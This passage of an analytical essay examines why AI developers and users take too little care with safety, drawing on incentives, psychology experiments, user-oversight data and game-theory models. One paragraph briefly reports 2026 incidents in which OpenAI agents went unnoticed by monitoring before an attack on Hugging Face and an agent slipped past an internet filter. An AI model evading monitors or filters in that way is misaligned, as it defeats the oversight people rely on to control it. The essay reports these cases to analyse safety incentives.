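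The experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect. If half the participants saw the code, each group had about 84 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a true difference of ten percentage points on a single yes-or-no question. A consistent effect across the 11 stories would have been easier to detect. The participants also said only what they would do, with no deadline or angry client to worry about. A code that doesn't affect answers under those conditions seems unlikely to do much on its own when following it could mean missing a deadline or angering a client.

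Participants who had heard a news story about a particular kind of misconduct were less likely to say they would do the same, according to It Will Never Work in Theory (2022), a site that summarises software research. The sample for this comparison was very small. Participants were also not randomly assigned to hear the news, so those who had heard it may already have cared more about ethics.

In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, required authors to include a statement on the wider impact of their research. The next year it replaced the statement with a checklist that included questions about possible harm. Authors usually write their papers after finishing the research, so having to write a statement can change the project only if they think about the requirement beforehand. Counting statements would show only whether authors follow the rule, so to see whether it works, we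 would have to check whether they drop or redesign dangerous projects, or publish fewer dangerous details.

A checklist can give an employee an official reason to raise a problem, but *Power and Play* notes that such tools can also make concerns that aren't on the list seem illegitimate. Ali and colleagues describe engineers who, when shown a tool for measuring fairness, asked what score they had to reach. They wanted to pass the test, but there was often no agreed score that would make a system fair. Ali and colleagues also cite a survey in which 80% of algorithm auditors said companies had failed to carry out some of their recommendations.

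Public exposure by outsiders has worked better in at least some cases. When Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested several companies' facial analysis software and published the results, the companies responded, and Rakova and colleagues report that audits like this have sometimes led to concrete changes in products. A published audit makes it harder for a company to do nothing, because customers and journalists can see the problem. This helps with the difficulty the ethics staff faced when they tried to persuade managers with private evidence.

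Employees can also act together. A company can replace one engineer, but replacing hundreds at once is expensive. *Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability* (Boag, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) collects 150 documented collective actions by technology workers and studies several successful campaigns. In 2018, for example, Google decided not to renew a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon after thousands of employees protested. Palantir, however, kept a contract with the US immigration authorities even though its chief executive said that some of his favourite employees had left over it. Documented campaigns tend to be the larger ones, so they probably make collective action look more effective than it is.

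Legal protection for whistleblowers, people who report wrongdoing or danger at their own organisation, could reduce what an employee loses by raising a concern alone. The engineer in the earlier example faces an average loss of $90,000 if she raises a concern. Suppose that doing so would lower by one percentage point the chance of an accident that would cost strangers $100 million, saving them $1 million on average. If she cares about a stranger's loss a twentieth as much as her own, that saving is worth $50,000 to her, so she stays silent. A law that let her recover half of any loss would reduce her average loss to $45,000, so she would speak. The law wouldn't change the decision of someone who cared only about herself, because she would still lose money, but a reward for useful reports could.

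In 2025 California passed SB 53, which protects some employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic dangers, mainly those whose job is to assess or manage such risks. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, which supports employees who want to report a danger, has campaigned for a national law, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. Such laws are most useful to someone who knows about a hidden danger or a broken rule. Coxon had seen no compromise on safety at Anthropic, and the race he complained about was already public knowledge, so he would have had little to report under a whistleblower law.

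A rise in reports after such a law could mean that employees feel safer reporting concerns, but also that companies have become more dangerous or that people are reporting trivial problems. Regulators could learn more by checking how many reports were accurate, whether the companies fixed the problems, and whether the people who reported them still had their jobs a year later.

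## Which psychological tendencies reduce safety effort?

People can take too little care even when they gain nothing from a fast release and nobody would punish them for raising a concern. They may underestimate the danger or assume that a colleague is dealing with it. These errors add to the effect of bad incentives. In the first section's example, where doubling the effort halves the probability of harm, a developer who bears a hundredth of the harm puts in a tenth of the ideal effort. If she also believes the danger is a quarter of its true size, she puts in a twentieth.

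Psychologists and sociologists have described several tendencies that could reduce safety effort. Most of their evidence comes from students or other industries, so we usually have to infer whether it applies to AI developers.

### Leaving it to someone else

A person who witnesses an emergency is less likely to help if she thinks others have noticed it too. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) recruited 72 psychology students to discuss their personal problems over an intercom, each alone in a room. The other voices were recordings, including one of a man who mentioned that he was prone to seizures and later began to choke and beg for help.

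Of the students who thought only they could hear him, 85% reported the seizure before his voice cut out about two minutes later. The share was 62% among students who thought one other person was listening, and 31% among those who thought four others were.

Darley and Latané suggest that a larger group spreads the duty to help and the blame for not helping, and lets each person assume that someone else is already doing something. Many of the students who stayed in their rooms had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right, so they weren't indifferent. They also said that the other listeners hadn't affected what they did. If people don't notice this effect on themselves, interviews with AI developers will tend to miss it.

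The victim was almost as likely to get help from five bystanders as from one, but he had to wait longer. If five people each have a 31% chance of helping and decide independently, at least one of them will help about 84% of the time. Darley and Latané calculated that after 45 seconds, a lone bystander would have helped about half the time, while a group of five would never have helped.

Later studies confirm that individuals help less when others are present, but they make the effect look less alarming. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined results from more than 7,700 participants and found that other bystanders reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation, which is fairly small. The effect was weaker when the emergency was dangerous and when the bystanders knew each other. *Would I be Helped?* (Philpot, Liebst and colleagues) examined security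 camera footage of 219 real conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander tried to calm things down or help the victim in 91% of them, and each additional bystander raised the odds of this by about 10%.

Even so, an average of about 16 people were present and fewer than four of them stepped in. That is enough to stop a fight, and one person may be enough to report a dangerous fault in an AI system. It isn't enough when safety depends on everyone's effort, as when every team has to check its own product. Colleagues at an AI company know each other and can ask who is handling a problem, which should weaken the bystander effect, but a flaw in a model is rarely as obvious as a street fight.

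For *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 product managers who used generative AI in their work or built it into products. Some, usually at large companies, did little about responsible use because they believed other teams were handling it. One said, "I'm just trusting my colleagues have already approved this". Yet engineers and ethics staff tend to see product managers as the people who decide.

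Trusting another team can be reasonable, since a large company may well have a team that checks these things and it would be wasteful for everyone to repeat its work. It is a mistake when nobody has asked whether that team exists. Incentives could produce the same inaction, since another interviewee said that promotions were "very tied to shipping stuff".

Smith and colleagues also surveyed 303 people in product jobs, many of them outside the technology industry. When asked what made responsible use difficult, 77% said it was unclear what responsibility looked like, 39% mentioned a lack of training and 37% a lack of incentives. Only 17% said they were unclear about what others expected or how the matter concerned their role, the closest option to diffused responsibility. Confusion therefore seems more common than leaving the work to others, unless respondents, like Darley and Latané's students,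 didn't realise they were doing so. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of 161 studies, also supports confusion as the explanation. It found that practitioners have become more aware of responsible AI but often lack the expertise, training and organisational support to do it well.

Developers disagree about whether they are responsible for the harm AI systems do. One interviewee in *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) said no particular group was responsible because AI systems are "bits on bits on bits on bits", but some developers in the same study called on their peers to accept responsibility. Many of the practitioners surveyed for *An Empirical Study on Decision-Making Aspects in Responsible Software Engineering for AI* (2025) also said they felt highly responsible for the ethical effects of what they build. But this is easy to say in a survey, and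 a person can feel responsible and still wait for someone else to act, as the students did.

If diffusion of responsibility is the problem, a company can reduce it cheaply by naming one person who must approve each release. In Smith and colleagues' survey, people whose employer had a policy on generative AI had about 14 times the odds of doing adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. The policies may have caused some of that difference, but companies that take testing seriously are also more likely to write a policy.

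### Insensitivity to scale

A manager is insensitive to scale if they budget the same amount for fixing an AI flaw that could hurt a thousand people as for one that could hurt a million. In the usual example of this tendency, Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992), in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, asked people in shopping malls how much their household would pay for nets to keep migrating waterfowl from dying in oil ponds. Some read that the nets would save 2,000 birds, some 20,000 and some 200,000. The average answers usually quoted are $80, $78 and $88, so people offered about 10% more to save a hundred times as many birds.

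A common explanation is that people picture a single dying bird and pay according to how that image makes them feel. Daniel Kahneman and Jack Knetsch proposed that people are buying the moral satisfaction of contributing to a good cause, which a small contribution to a small cause can provide just as well.

But the bird study has several weaknesses. Desvousges and colleagues excluded 29% of the 1,205 questionnaires, mostly because people named no amount or objected to the question. The economist Michael Hanemann pointed out that the questionnaires also described the deaths as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of all the birds, so someone who read the percentages carefully would have seen three small numbers. Exxon paid for the research. It faced claims for the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill and stood to gain if courts distrusted such surveys, though one of the researchers says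 the company put no pressure on them.

Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, blames insensitivity to scope on bad survey design. Respondents may doubt that the programme would work, for example, or treat a vaguely described project as a symbol of a larger one. Carson found more than 30 tests that compared separate groups of people. He also rechecked Kahneman's claim that Toronto residents would pay only slightly more to protect the fish in all of Ontario's lakes than in one small area, and found that Kahneman's own graph implied they would pay about 50% more.

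That answers the claim that people ignore scale completely, but 50% more may still be far too little for a whole province of lakes. Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2012), in *Adequate responsiveness to scope in contingent valuation*, note that the standard test checks only whether people pay more for more, not whether the increase is large enough. They found just three studies that made it possible to judge this. (Desvousges was defending his earlier conclusion here, as Carson was defending a method he uses himself.)

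None of these surveys asked about AI. If AI developers respond to scale in the same way, they will spend too little on the largest dangers compared with the small ones, though not necessarily too little overall. The man in Grace's second case, who values humanity's future less than ten times as much as his career, may be an example. But this could be his considered view rather than a mistake.

Showing a manager the figures for both flaws together can help reveal whether she neglected the numbers by accident. If she immediately changes her budget, she probably did. Kahneman argued that earlier researchers had missed this kind of neglect because they asked each person about several amounts, which makes the difference in scale hard to overlook.

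### Optimism about one's own risk

In *Unrealistic Optimism about Future Life Events* (1980), Neil Weinstein asked college students to compare their chances of various events with those of their classmates. On average, the students thought they were more likely than others to experience good events and less likely to experience bad ones. Weinstein suggested that people think of the precautions they take and forget that others take them too.

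Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn argued in 2011 that people who judge their risks accurately could give the same answers. Suppose that 5 students in 100 will get a certain disease and that all 100 already know whether they will. The average risk is 5%, so 95 of them correctly say that their own risk is below average. On a scale from −3 (much lower than average) to +3 (much higher), those 95 answer −3 and the other 5 answer +3. The group's average is −2.7, which looks like extreme optimism although nobody is wrong. The distortion is greatest when the misfortune is rare. A better test is to record people's predictions and compare them with what happens.

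This kind of optimism may not matter for extinction, because developers can't expect to survive when everyone else dies. But they can still be too optimistic about their own companies. Suppose each of four laboratories thinks it has a 1% chance of causing a disaster if it leads the race, and that each of its rivals has a 3% chance. Each then believes it would make the world safer by getting ahead. If the true figure is 3% for all of them, the risk is the same whichever one leads, and their hurry adds to it.

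Weinstein didn't study companies, so this is an inference. Laboratories may have other reasons to rate themselves highly. Staff know their own safeguards in detail and may know little about a rival's, and a company that calls itself careful may attract customers and recruits. Researchers could rule out some of these explanations by privately asking staff to estimate how often their models will fail a future test and comparing the estimates with the results. Staff who are merely better informed should predict the failures accurately, while optimists should predict too few.

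### Believing what it pays to believe

People can also accept a convenient conclusion on evidence that would not otherwise persuade them. In the 1990s, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues tested this with a lawsuit over a road accident. One student played the injured motorcyclist, who was suing for $100,000, and another played the driver. Both read the same file, and each privately predicted what a judge who had read it would award, earning a bonus for accuracy. They then bargained for real money. Delay cost them both, and the judge's award applied if they failed to agree.

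The motorcyclists expected higher awards than the drivers. In the most informative version, some pairs learned their sides before reading the file and others afterwards. Pairs who knew their sides beforehand predicted awards about $18,500 apart on average, and 28% of them failed to agree. For pairs who found out afterwards, the gap was about $7,000, and 6% failed to agree. Everyone had the same reason to bargain hard once the talks began, so the difference between the groups came from how they had read the file.

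Babcock and colleagues also found the effect among union and school board negotiators in Pennsylvania. When asked which other districts were comparable to theirs, the unions listed districts that paid teachers more. These negotiators may have been bargaining, whereas the students had a financial reason to predict the judge's award honestly.

Employees of AI companies know which side they are on before they read anything about risk. Someone whose shares depend on fast progress may examine an alarming study for flaws and accept a reassuring one without much thought, though this again extends findings about lawsuits to AI. Company researchers gave O'Donovan and colleagues more relaxed answers, but that doesn't settle whether their jobs bias them, because worried people may avoid company jobs. Babcock and Loewenstein avoided this problem by assigning roles at random, but researchers can't randomly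 assign careers.

Some people with large stakes in AI publicly describe the risk as high, which seems to contradict the theory. They may still be biased towards beliefs that are harder to check. A researcher can admit that AI could kill everyone and keep his job with a clear conscience if he believes that his work helps, or that a rival would do worse. Both beliefs may be true, but he has a strong reason to want them to be.

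In a later experiment, Babcock and colleagues told the students about the bias and asked them to list the weaknesses in their own case. The share who failed to agree fell from 35% to 4%. A company could similarly require a manager who wants to release a model to list the best reasons for waiting.

### Getting used to warning signs

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard, because rubber O-ring seals in its booster rockets failed in the cold. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had argued against launching, but managers overruled them. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan described the decision as a case of the normalisation of deviance.

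*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) summarises Vaughan's account of the Challenger launch. Engineers had recorded damage to the seals on earlier flights, but each time the shuttle came back safely, the damage seemed more acceptable. Eventually the burden of proof reversed, and people who wanted to wait had to prove that the launch was unsafe. On Vaughan's account, the managers sincerely believed the launch was safe and didn't knowingly risk the astronauts' lives to keep to the schedule.

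The managers did have some evidence for that belief, because the shuttle had flown 24 times before without losing a crew. Barkett and colleagues therefore go too far when they call it logically invalid to treat the absence of disaster as evidence of safety. That record is about twice as likely if the risk of disaster on each flight is 1% as it is if the risk is 4%. A manager who had considered the two equally likely should have ended up about two-thirds confident in the lower figure. This is weak evidence of safety, and the damaged seals were evidence of danger. The managers' mistake was to give the safe landings too much weight and the damage too little.

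Incentives could explain the launch too. According to *Dysmemic Pressure* (2025), NASA judged its programme managers by how often they launched, and Congress and the White House were pressing the agency to keep to its schedule. A manager who wanted a good review had a reason to approve the flight whether or not he had grown used to damaged seals. The two causes can also combine, since a manager under pressure to launch will find it convenient to regard the damage as normal.

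Barkett and colleagues apply Vaughan's idea to AI. Each model a company releases without a catastrophe makes it harder to argue for stricter tests of the next one, even though the next one is more capable and earlier models' records are weaker evidence of its safety. They recommend requiring separate evidence of safety for each new generation, and giving the power to stop a release to people outside the chain of managers who want to ship it.

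Their argument is mostly an analogy, as they admit. They compare AI companies with the organisations behind three famous failures: a NASA disaster, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Nobody investigates organisations that tolerated small faults and avoided disaster as thoroughly. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found the same tolerance of faults in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail, but the review doesn't show how often it leads to disaster. AI companies are also more aware of the danger than NASA or Boeing were at a similar stage.

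The events of 2026 only partly fit the theory that people get used to warnings and come to treat faults as normal. OpenAI's monitoring missed what its agents were doing before the attack on Hugging Face, so staff saw no warning they could get used to. OpenAI also didn't treat it as normal when an agent slipped past an internet filter, and soon began its second pause. But a major incident had just happened, and the habit of treating faults as normal develops over years without one.

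Barkett and colleagues propose to test the theory with the companies' published safety policies. Companies that are learning should revise their policies after new information about safety, while companies that are drifting should loosen them after a rival makes progress. But a company that deliberately cut safety to save money would also loosen its policies then, so this test can't distinguish drift from a deliberate choice. A better test could be whether new employees are alarmed by faults that colleagues with the same pay and deadlines ignore. If they are, the colleagues have probably got used to the faults.

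### Tendencies that push the other way

Other tendencies make people too worried. In 1983 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group to estimate the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. Another group estimated the chance of an earthquake in California that would cause such a flood. The second group gave the higher figure, although the first group's question also covered floods caused by earthquakes in California. Added details make a story easier to imagine even though they make it less likely. An AI disaster that needs five steps, each with an 80% chance of following from the one before, has a 33% chance of happening, but readers of a well-told scenario may give a much higher estimate.

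Discussion can also make groups more alarmed. In a 2005 experiment in Colorado, people from liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs discussed topics such as global warming with others from their own city. The Boulder groups became more liberal, and the Colorado Springs groups mostly became more conservative. People who already fear AI may likewise become more afraid by discussing it mainly with one another, especially if they admire whoever gives the most frightening forecast. Optimists who talk mainly with one another should become more optimistic for the same reason. Companies can also gain from alarm. Barkett and colleagues note that talking about safety has become part of some laboratories' commercial identity.

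People's choice of job can divide them by how risky they think AI is, even if nobody is biased. Suppose the true risk is 5%, and honest researchers err in both directions, so that half estimate 1% and half estimate 9%. If those who estimate 9% go into safety work and those who estimate 1% build new models, the average estimate is still correct, but everyone in safety overestimates the danger and everyone who builds the models underestimates it. Safety researchers will then work harder than the true risk justifies, while the people who decide when to release a model will be too relaxed.

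Evidence about these tendencies doesn't show whether AI developers worry too much or too little overall. Finding five reasons to expect too little worry and three to expect too much wouldn't show that developers worry too little, because the reasons differ in strength and affect different people. A vivid scenario might also give a developer who had never thought about the danger a more accurate view of it.

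### Separating bias from incentive

We can separate bias from incentive by making people bear all the losses from their own mistakes. People who took too little care only because someone else would suffer should then take enough, while those who misjudged the danger should still take too little.

An experiment could test how much of the neglect of safety comes from incentives rather than psychological tendencies. Experimenters could give software developers $150 each and ask them to run an AI agent that sometimes causes a $100 loss. For $5, a developer can buy a check that lowers the chance of the loss from 20% to 5%. The check reduces the expected loss by $15, but the developers have to estimate this from records of earlier runs. Half the developers bear any loss themselves, out of their $150, and for the other half a stranger bears it. If 90% buy the check to protect themselves and 40%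 buy it to protect a stranger, incentives explain most of the neglect. If 40% buy it in both groups, incentives explain little of it.

The developers who don't protect themselves might have misread the records, or they might understand the odds and enjoy a gamble. To find out which, a third group could bear the loss themselves and be told the true odds. If far more of this group bought the check, mistaken beliefs were the problem. Those beliefs could still be honest mistakes by people with no experience of reading such records, but if nearly all the errors understated the danger, that would suggest a bias.

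An old experiment by Latané and Darley suggests that free riding isn't the only reason people fail to report a danger. Students filled in a questionnaire while smoke poured into the room through a vent. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported it. When two actors sat beside them and calmly ignored the smoke, only 10% did. Free riding can't explain why they kept quiet, because they would have been in the fire themselves and could see that nobody else was going to report it. They probably took the actors' calm as a sign that there was no danger, though some may have wanted to avoid looking foolish. This is worrying for AI because people who are unsure about its dangers also look to see whether their colleagues seem alarmed.

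Self-serving judgement is harder to test in this way because incentives create the bias. A manager who has spent years persuading himself that his product is safe may still believe it after a new law makes him pay for accidents. A better test would follow Babcock and Loewenstein and vary when people learn what they have at stake. Employees of AI companies could estimate an unnamed model's risk from its test results, with a reward for accuracy. Half would learn beforehand that the model is their own company's, and the rest would learn this only afterwards. If those who knew beforehand gave lower estimates from the same results despite the reward, their loyalties probably affected their judgement.

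No experiment can make one person bear all the harm from a catastrophe that would kill eight billion people. The closest practical test is the first section's comparison of how careful a company is about dangers to itself, such as an AI agent deleting its research data, with how careful it is about dangers to strangers. If it is equally careless about both, making it pay for harming strangers probably won't be enough to make it careful.

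## Do users take too little care and ask for too little safety?

Users can make AI safer in two ways. They can take care when they use it, by checking its work and limiting what an AI agent may open, change or send. They can also choose a safer product, by paying more for it or leaving a provider they don't trust. Other people get part of the benefit, so in the basic model users do too little of each. But following some safety advice takes more effort than it could ever save, and a user who ignores that advice isn't underinvesting.

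### When ignoring advice makes sense

Security experts often call computer users lazy because they choose weak passwords and click past warnings. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argued that most of these users are behaving rationally. Advice is worth following only if

cost of following it < Δp · H,

where Δp is how much the advice lowers the yearly chance of becoming a victim and H is the harm to a victim. Everybody who follows the advice pays the cost, often every day, while only a few people would ever have become victims. If an attack hits 1% of users a year and costs each victim ten hours, even advice that stopped it completely would have to take less than a second a day.

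Herley's main example is phishing, in which a fake website tricks people into entering their passwords. Experts tell users to check the web address. If this takes a minute a day, it adds up to 365 minutes a year. Phishing caught about 0.37% of users a year, so if each victim lost ten hours, the average user lost 2.22 minutes. Following the advice therefore took 164 times as much time as the attacks did. Including the stolen money hardly changes the result, because Herley put American losses at $60 million a year, or 33 cents per user, and banks refunded most of it. His estimate was lower than most others, but even if total losses were ten times as large, the advice would still not be worth the time.

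Experts tend to describe the worst case, while users respond to what usually happens. Browsers warn people when they can't verify a website's identity, yet Herley found no evidence that such a warning had ever saved anyone from harm. He didn't conclude that all security advice is bad, and he admitted that nobody knew how often most attacks succeed, which makes it hard to show whether a given piece of advice is worth the effort.

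Herley mostly uses "externalities" to mean indirect losses, such as the time users spend dealing with attacks and following advice. His phishing calculation leaves out harm to third parties, such as when criminals use a stolen email account to cheat the victim's friends. If that harm is large, ignoring the advice can be rational for the user but still bad for society.

### One approval request

Many AI agents ask for permission before they change a file or run a command. Suppose a user needs 30 seconds to read a request properly and her time is worth $60 an hour, so reading costs her 50 cents. One request in 1,000 would cause an accident, and careful reading catches half of those. Each reading then prevents 1/2,000 of an accident on average. The value of that depends on what the agent wants to change:

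| What the agent wants to change | User's loss in an accident | Other people's loss | Value of reading to the user | Value to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A draft of her report | $20 | $0 | 1 cent | 1 cent |
| The only copy of her accounts | $2,000 | $0 | $1 | $1 |
| A database her customers rely on | $200 | $2,000 | 10 cents | $1.10 |

Reading the first request would waste the user's time, and she would read the second out of self-interest alone. She takes too little care with the third. The benefit to society of reading it is worth more than twice the time it takes, but the benefit to her is worth only a fifth of that time. She would read it only if she cared about other people's losses at least 40% as much as her own.

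She also has to know which kind of request she is looking at. Suppose 90 of every 100 requests concern drafts, 10 concern the database, and they all look alike. Reading one is then worth only about 12 cents on average, counting the benefit to everyone, so even a completely unselfish user would click "approve" every time.

Limiting the agent's access can be a better use of her time, because she doesn't have to repeat it for every request. If ten minutes of setup, worth $10 of her time, prevented all damage to the database, it would pay for itself after 50 database requests even if she were selfish. But the limits also stop the agent from doing some useful work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes isolating an agent as safe but hard to maintain, because users have to configure each new ability and some tasks need internet access.

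### What users of coding agents do

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, accept 93% of its permission requests. Anthropic says that people grow tired of clicking and stop paying close attention. But if one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a user who judged every request correctly would still accept 99.9%. To measure carelessness, we need to know what share of dangerous requests people accept. A company could find out by occasionally inserting a harmless imitation of a dangerous request, as employers do when they test staff with fake phishing emails.

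Users can also let Claude Code act without asking for permission. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did it in more than 40%. However, experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops).

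Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but they do it by watching it work and stepping in when something goes wrong, rather than by approving each action. This is plausible, since a user who watches the important steps closely may catch more mistakes than one who approves a hundred requests without reading them.

The figures are weaker evidence that this is what happened. The Decoder, a news site about AI, took them to show that experienced users "don't intervene much more often", and about 91% of those users' turns ran without interruption. Most of the common reasons for interrupting had little to do with safety. In 32% of cases users wanted to correct the agent or give it missing technical information, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some of those corrections may have prevented harm, but an interruption can come too late, because an agent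 can delete a file in less than a second. People who kept using Claude Code for 750 sessions may also have trusted it more from the beginning.

Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that its customers had built on its models. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of them. People were less often involved in the most complex tasks (67%) than in the simplest (87%), perhaps because approving each step is impractical when there are many. Only 0.8% seemed to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. Anthropic used Claude to make these judgements, and Claude often couldn't see the whole system around an agent.

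If the 0.8% figure is roughly right, users who checked only irreversible actions would read about eight of every 1,000 requests. At 30 seconds each, that would take four minutes instead of more than eight hours. They would miss reversible mistakes, which still do harm until someone notices them.

### Relying on AI too much

A user who doesn't check an AI's work may have correctly judged that checking isn't worth the time. Or she may think the AI is more reliable than it is, which is a mistake even if she cares only about herself. An observer couldn't tell these cases apart, but showing her the AI's error rate would help only in the second.

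*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) describes an experiment that can measure this kind of trust. Participants bid for the chance to use an AI tool on a task that pays 50 cents if they succeed. The experimenters then draw a random price, and anyone who bid at least that much pays it and does the task. Participants do best to bid what they think the chance is worth, because the bid affects only whether they play, not what they pay. If we ignore effort and attitudes to risk, someone who bids 40 cents expects to succeed 80% of the time. If such people succeeded only 60% of the time, they would be overvaluing the tool by 10 cents per task.

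Participants in this experiment risk only their own money. Knowing how far to trust an AI doesn't guarantee that users take enough care, because a user could predict its errors perfectly and still leave them for someone else to deal with.

### Paying for a safer product

People will pay for protection when they know it works. *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants would lose money if their data leaked and could bid for a label that guaranteed no leak. Their average bid was close to the theoretical optimum. Those who chose the personalised AI service bid more than the theory predicted, although they had seemed less worried about privacy.

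This is some evidence against the idea that users don't care about safety. But the label was perfectly reliable, and according to the paper, probably few real labels could send such a strong signal. The bidders were also protecting themselves, so an experiment in which the leak harmed strangers would be better evidence about underinvestment.

People don't seem willing to spend much on AI agents in general. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), median offers ranged from $2 a month for help with mental health to $8.99 for help at work, and most of the medians were $5. People who trusted AI more were more likely to be willing to pay something, but among those willing to pay, people with more trust did not offer noticeably more. Trust can therefore bring a company customers, which gives it more reason to protect its reputation by being careful, though it may be able to spend less by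 only appearing trustworthy.

The study had no questions about paying for safety, but if 100 million subscribers each paid another 50 cents a month, they would raise $600 million a year. But if the money went to research that protected everyone, each subscriber could benefit without paying.

### Why buyers can't see safety

If one agent causes a serious accident once in 10,000 tasks and another once in 5,000, a user has a 90% chance of seeing no accident in 1,000 tasks with the safer agent and an 82% chance with the more dangerous one. She can therefore learn very little from her own experience about which one she has, and she may never hear about harm to strangers.

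Careless products can drive out safer ones when buyers can't tell them apart. Suppose a safe agent costs $6 a month more to make than a careless one and is worth $10 a month more to buyers. If buyers can't tell which is which and think half of all agents are safe, they will pay only $5 extra for either one. Both companies receive the $5, but only the careful company spends the $6. It would earn more by becoming careless, even though its customers would pay for the safer product if they could recognise it. An audit or label would help, as long as careless companies couldn't get one too.

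Customers can still punish a company by leaving after an accident. The break-ins of July 2026 offer a test of whether they do. If OpenAI and Anthropic lost a larger share of their customers afterwards than companies that weren't involved, safety was probably part of the reason. New models or price cuts in the same months would make the comparison less reliable. Even if few customers left, they might still care about safety, because switching can be expensive for someone whose work depends on one provider's tools.

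### Relying on a regulator

Users who can't judge a product could rely on a regulator to do it. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models this with evolutionary game theory, in which people tend to copy whoever is doing better. Users either adopt an AI system or don't. Developers either follow safety rules, which costs them money, or ignore them. Regulators either enforce the rules, which also costs money, or cut corners.

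A user gets a benefit b from a safe system and εb from an unsafe one. If ε is 0.5, an unsafe system gives half the benefit of a safe one. If ε is negative, using an unsafe system is worse than using no AI.

In the basic model, regulators receive funding whenever users adopt AI, whether or not they enforce the rules. Regulators always do better by not enforcing the rules, so they stop, and developers stop following them. Users then adopt unsafe AI if ε is positive and avoid AI if ε is negative. Heavier fines make no difference because regulators don't impose them.

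Rewarding regulators for catching unsafe developers only partly solves the problem. Once most developers follow the rules, regulators have few violations to find and stop looking, so unsafe systems return and the cycle repeats.

The outcome can be much better if users know the regulator's record and adopt AI only when that record is good. A regulator that doesn't enforce the rules properly then loses its funding. In Alalawi and colleagues' examples, the funding is worth 4, so enforcement is worthwhile for the regulator when it costs 0.5 but not when it costs 5. At the lower cost, the model can reach a state in which users trust AI, regulators enforce the rules and developers follow them. At the higher cost, users' caution can even leave them worse off, because they may reject unsafe systems that would still have been useful simply because no regulator has approved them.

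In the model, users learn the regulator's record without effort, and unsafe AI harms only the people who adopt it. In reality, following a regulator's work takes time, and one user's decision has almost no effect on the regulator's budget, so each user would rather leave the checking to others. And if the harm falls mainly on strangers, users lose little by trusting a bad regulator.

*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) adds the cost of checking and treats trust as checking less often. In one strategy, a user checks every time until a developer has behaved safely several times in a row. She then checks only occasionally, but goes back to checking every time if she finds a problem. If she requires 10 safe interactions in a row and then has a 10% chance of checking each later one, she checks a safe developer about 19 times in 100 interactions, instead of all 100.

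But good behaviour by developers weakens users' incentive to check. When all developers are safe, users who never check do slightly better than those who do, so other users copy them. Once few users check, a developer can save money by becoming unsafe, unless the penalty is larger than the saving. Bashir and colleagues find that AI can be both safe and widely used if penalties exceed the cost of safety and checking is easy enough for users to keep doing it occasionally. Neither model uses data on real users, so they mainly show a problem with incentives. A user who checks a developer or regulator also protects users who don't, and gets no reward for protecting them.

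### Wanting a slowdown while using AI more

*Will AI harm humans?*, a CBS News report on a September 2026 poll, finds that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Most also worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. Yet people use AI more and more. Anthropic reports that the share of projects on the code-sharing site GitHub showing signs of coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025. Users of Claude Code spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

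These are largely different people, since most Americans don't write software. But the same person could want a slowdown and use AI every day without contradicting herself. She might think today's models are safe enough but worry about later ones. Or she might think her own use makes no difference, like the client in Grace's example who hires the AI lawyer.

In that case she is in the same position as the researcher who would vote for society to fund safety work but wouldn't do it unpaid. If she gave up AI on her own, she would lose a useful tool and hardly slow development, so she has good reason to support a general slowdown and keep using AI until it happens.

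She may have answered the poll sincerely even though she uses AI. But her answer, like the researchers' survey answers, doesn't show how much she would give up for a slowdown. Pollsters could get a better idea by asking whether she would still want one if it delayed a useful medical treatment by a year.

Citizens may also demand too little safety from their governments. They can tell a pollster in seconds that AI should slow down, but they would need hours to find out which of several laws would make it safer. Since one vote rarely decides an election, each voter has a reason to leave this work to others. This could lead to weak laws, or to strict laws that do little good, because voters who haven't studied a law can't easily tell whether it would make AI safer.

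### Who should make the effort?

The people most exposed to a danger aren't always the ones who can best prevent it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk, using a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously and can change their answers after seeing one another's reasons. On a scale from 1 to 5, the median ratings for users and the affected public were 4 to 5 for vulnerability to nearly every risk, but at most about 3 for responsibility. Governance bodies, such as regulators, and developers of general-purpose AI received 4 to 5 for responsibility.

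One expert held developers responsible because they choose the design and the "critical parameters (such as default setting)". Another argued that the people affected lack the power to reduce the risks, so holding them responsible would misplace the blame. Saeri and colleagues compare this with aviation, where passengers suffer most in a crash but engineers, manufacturers and regulators have the main duty to prevent one.

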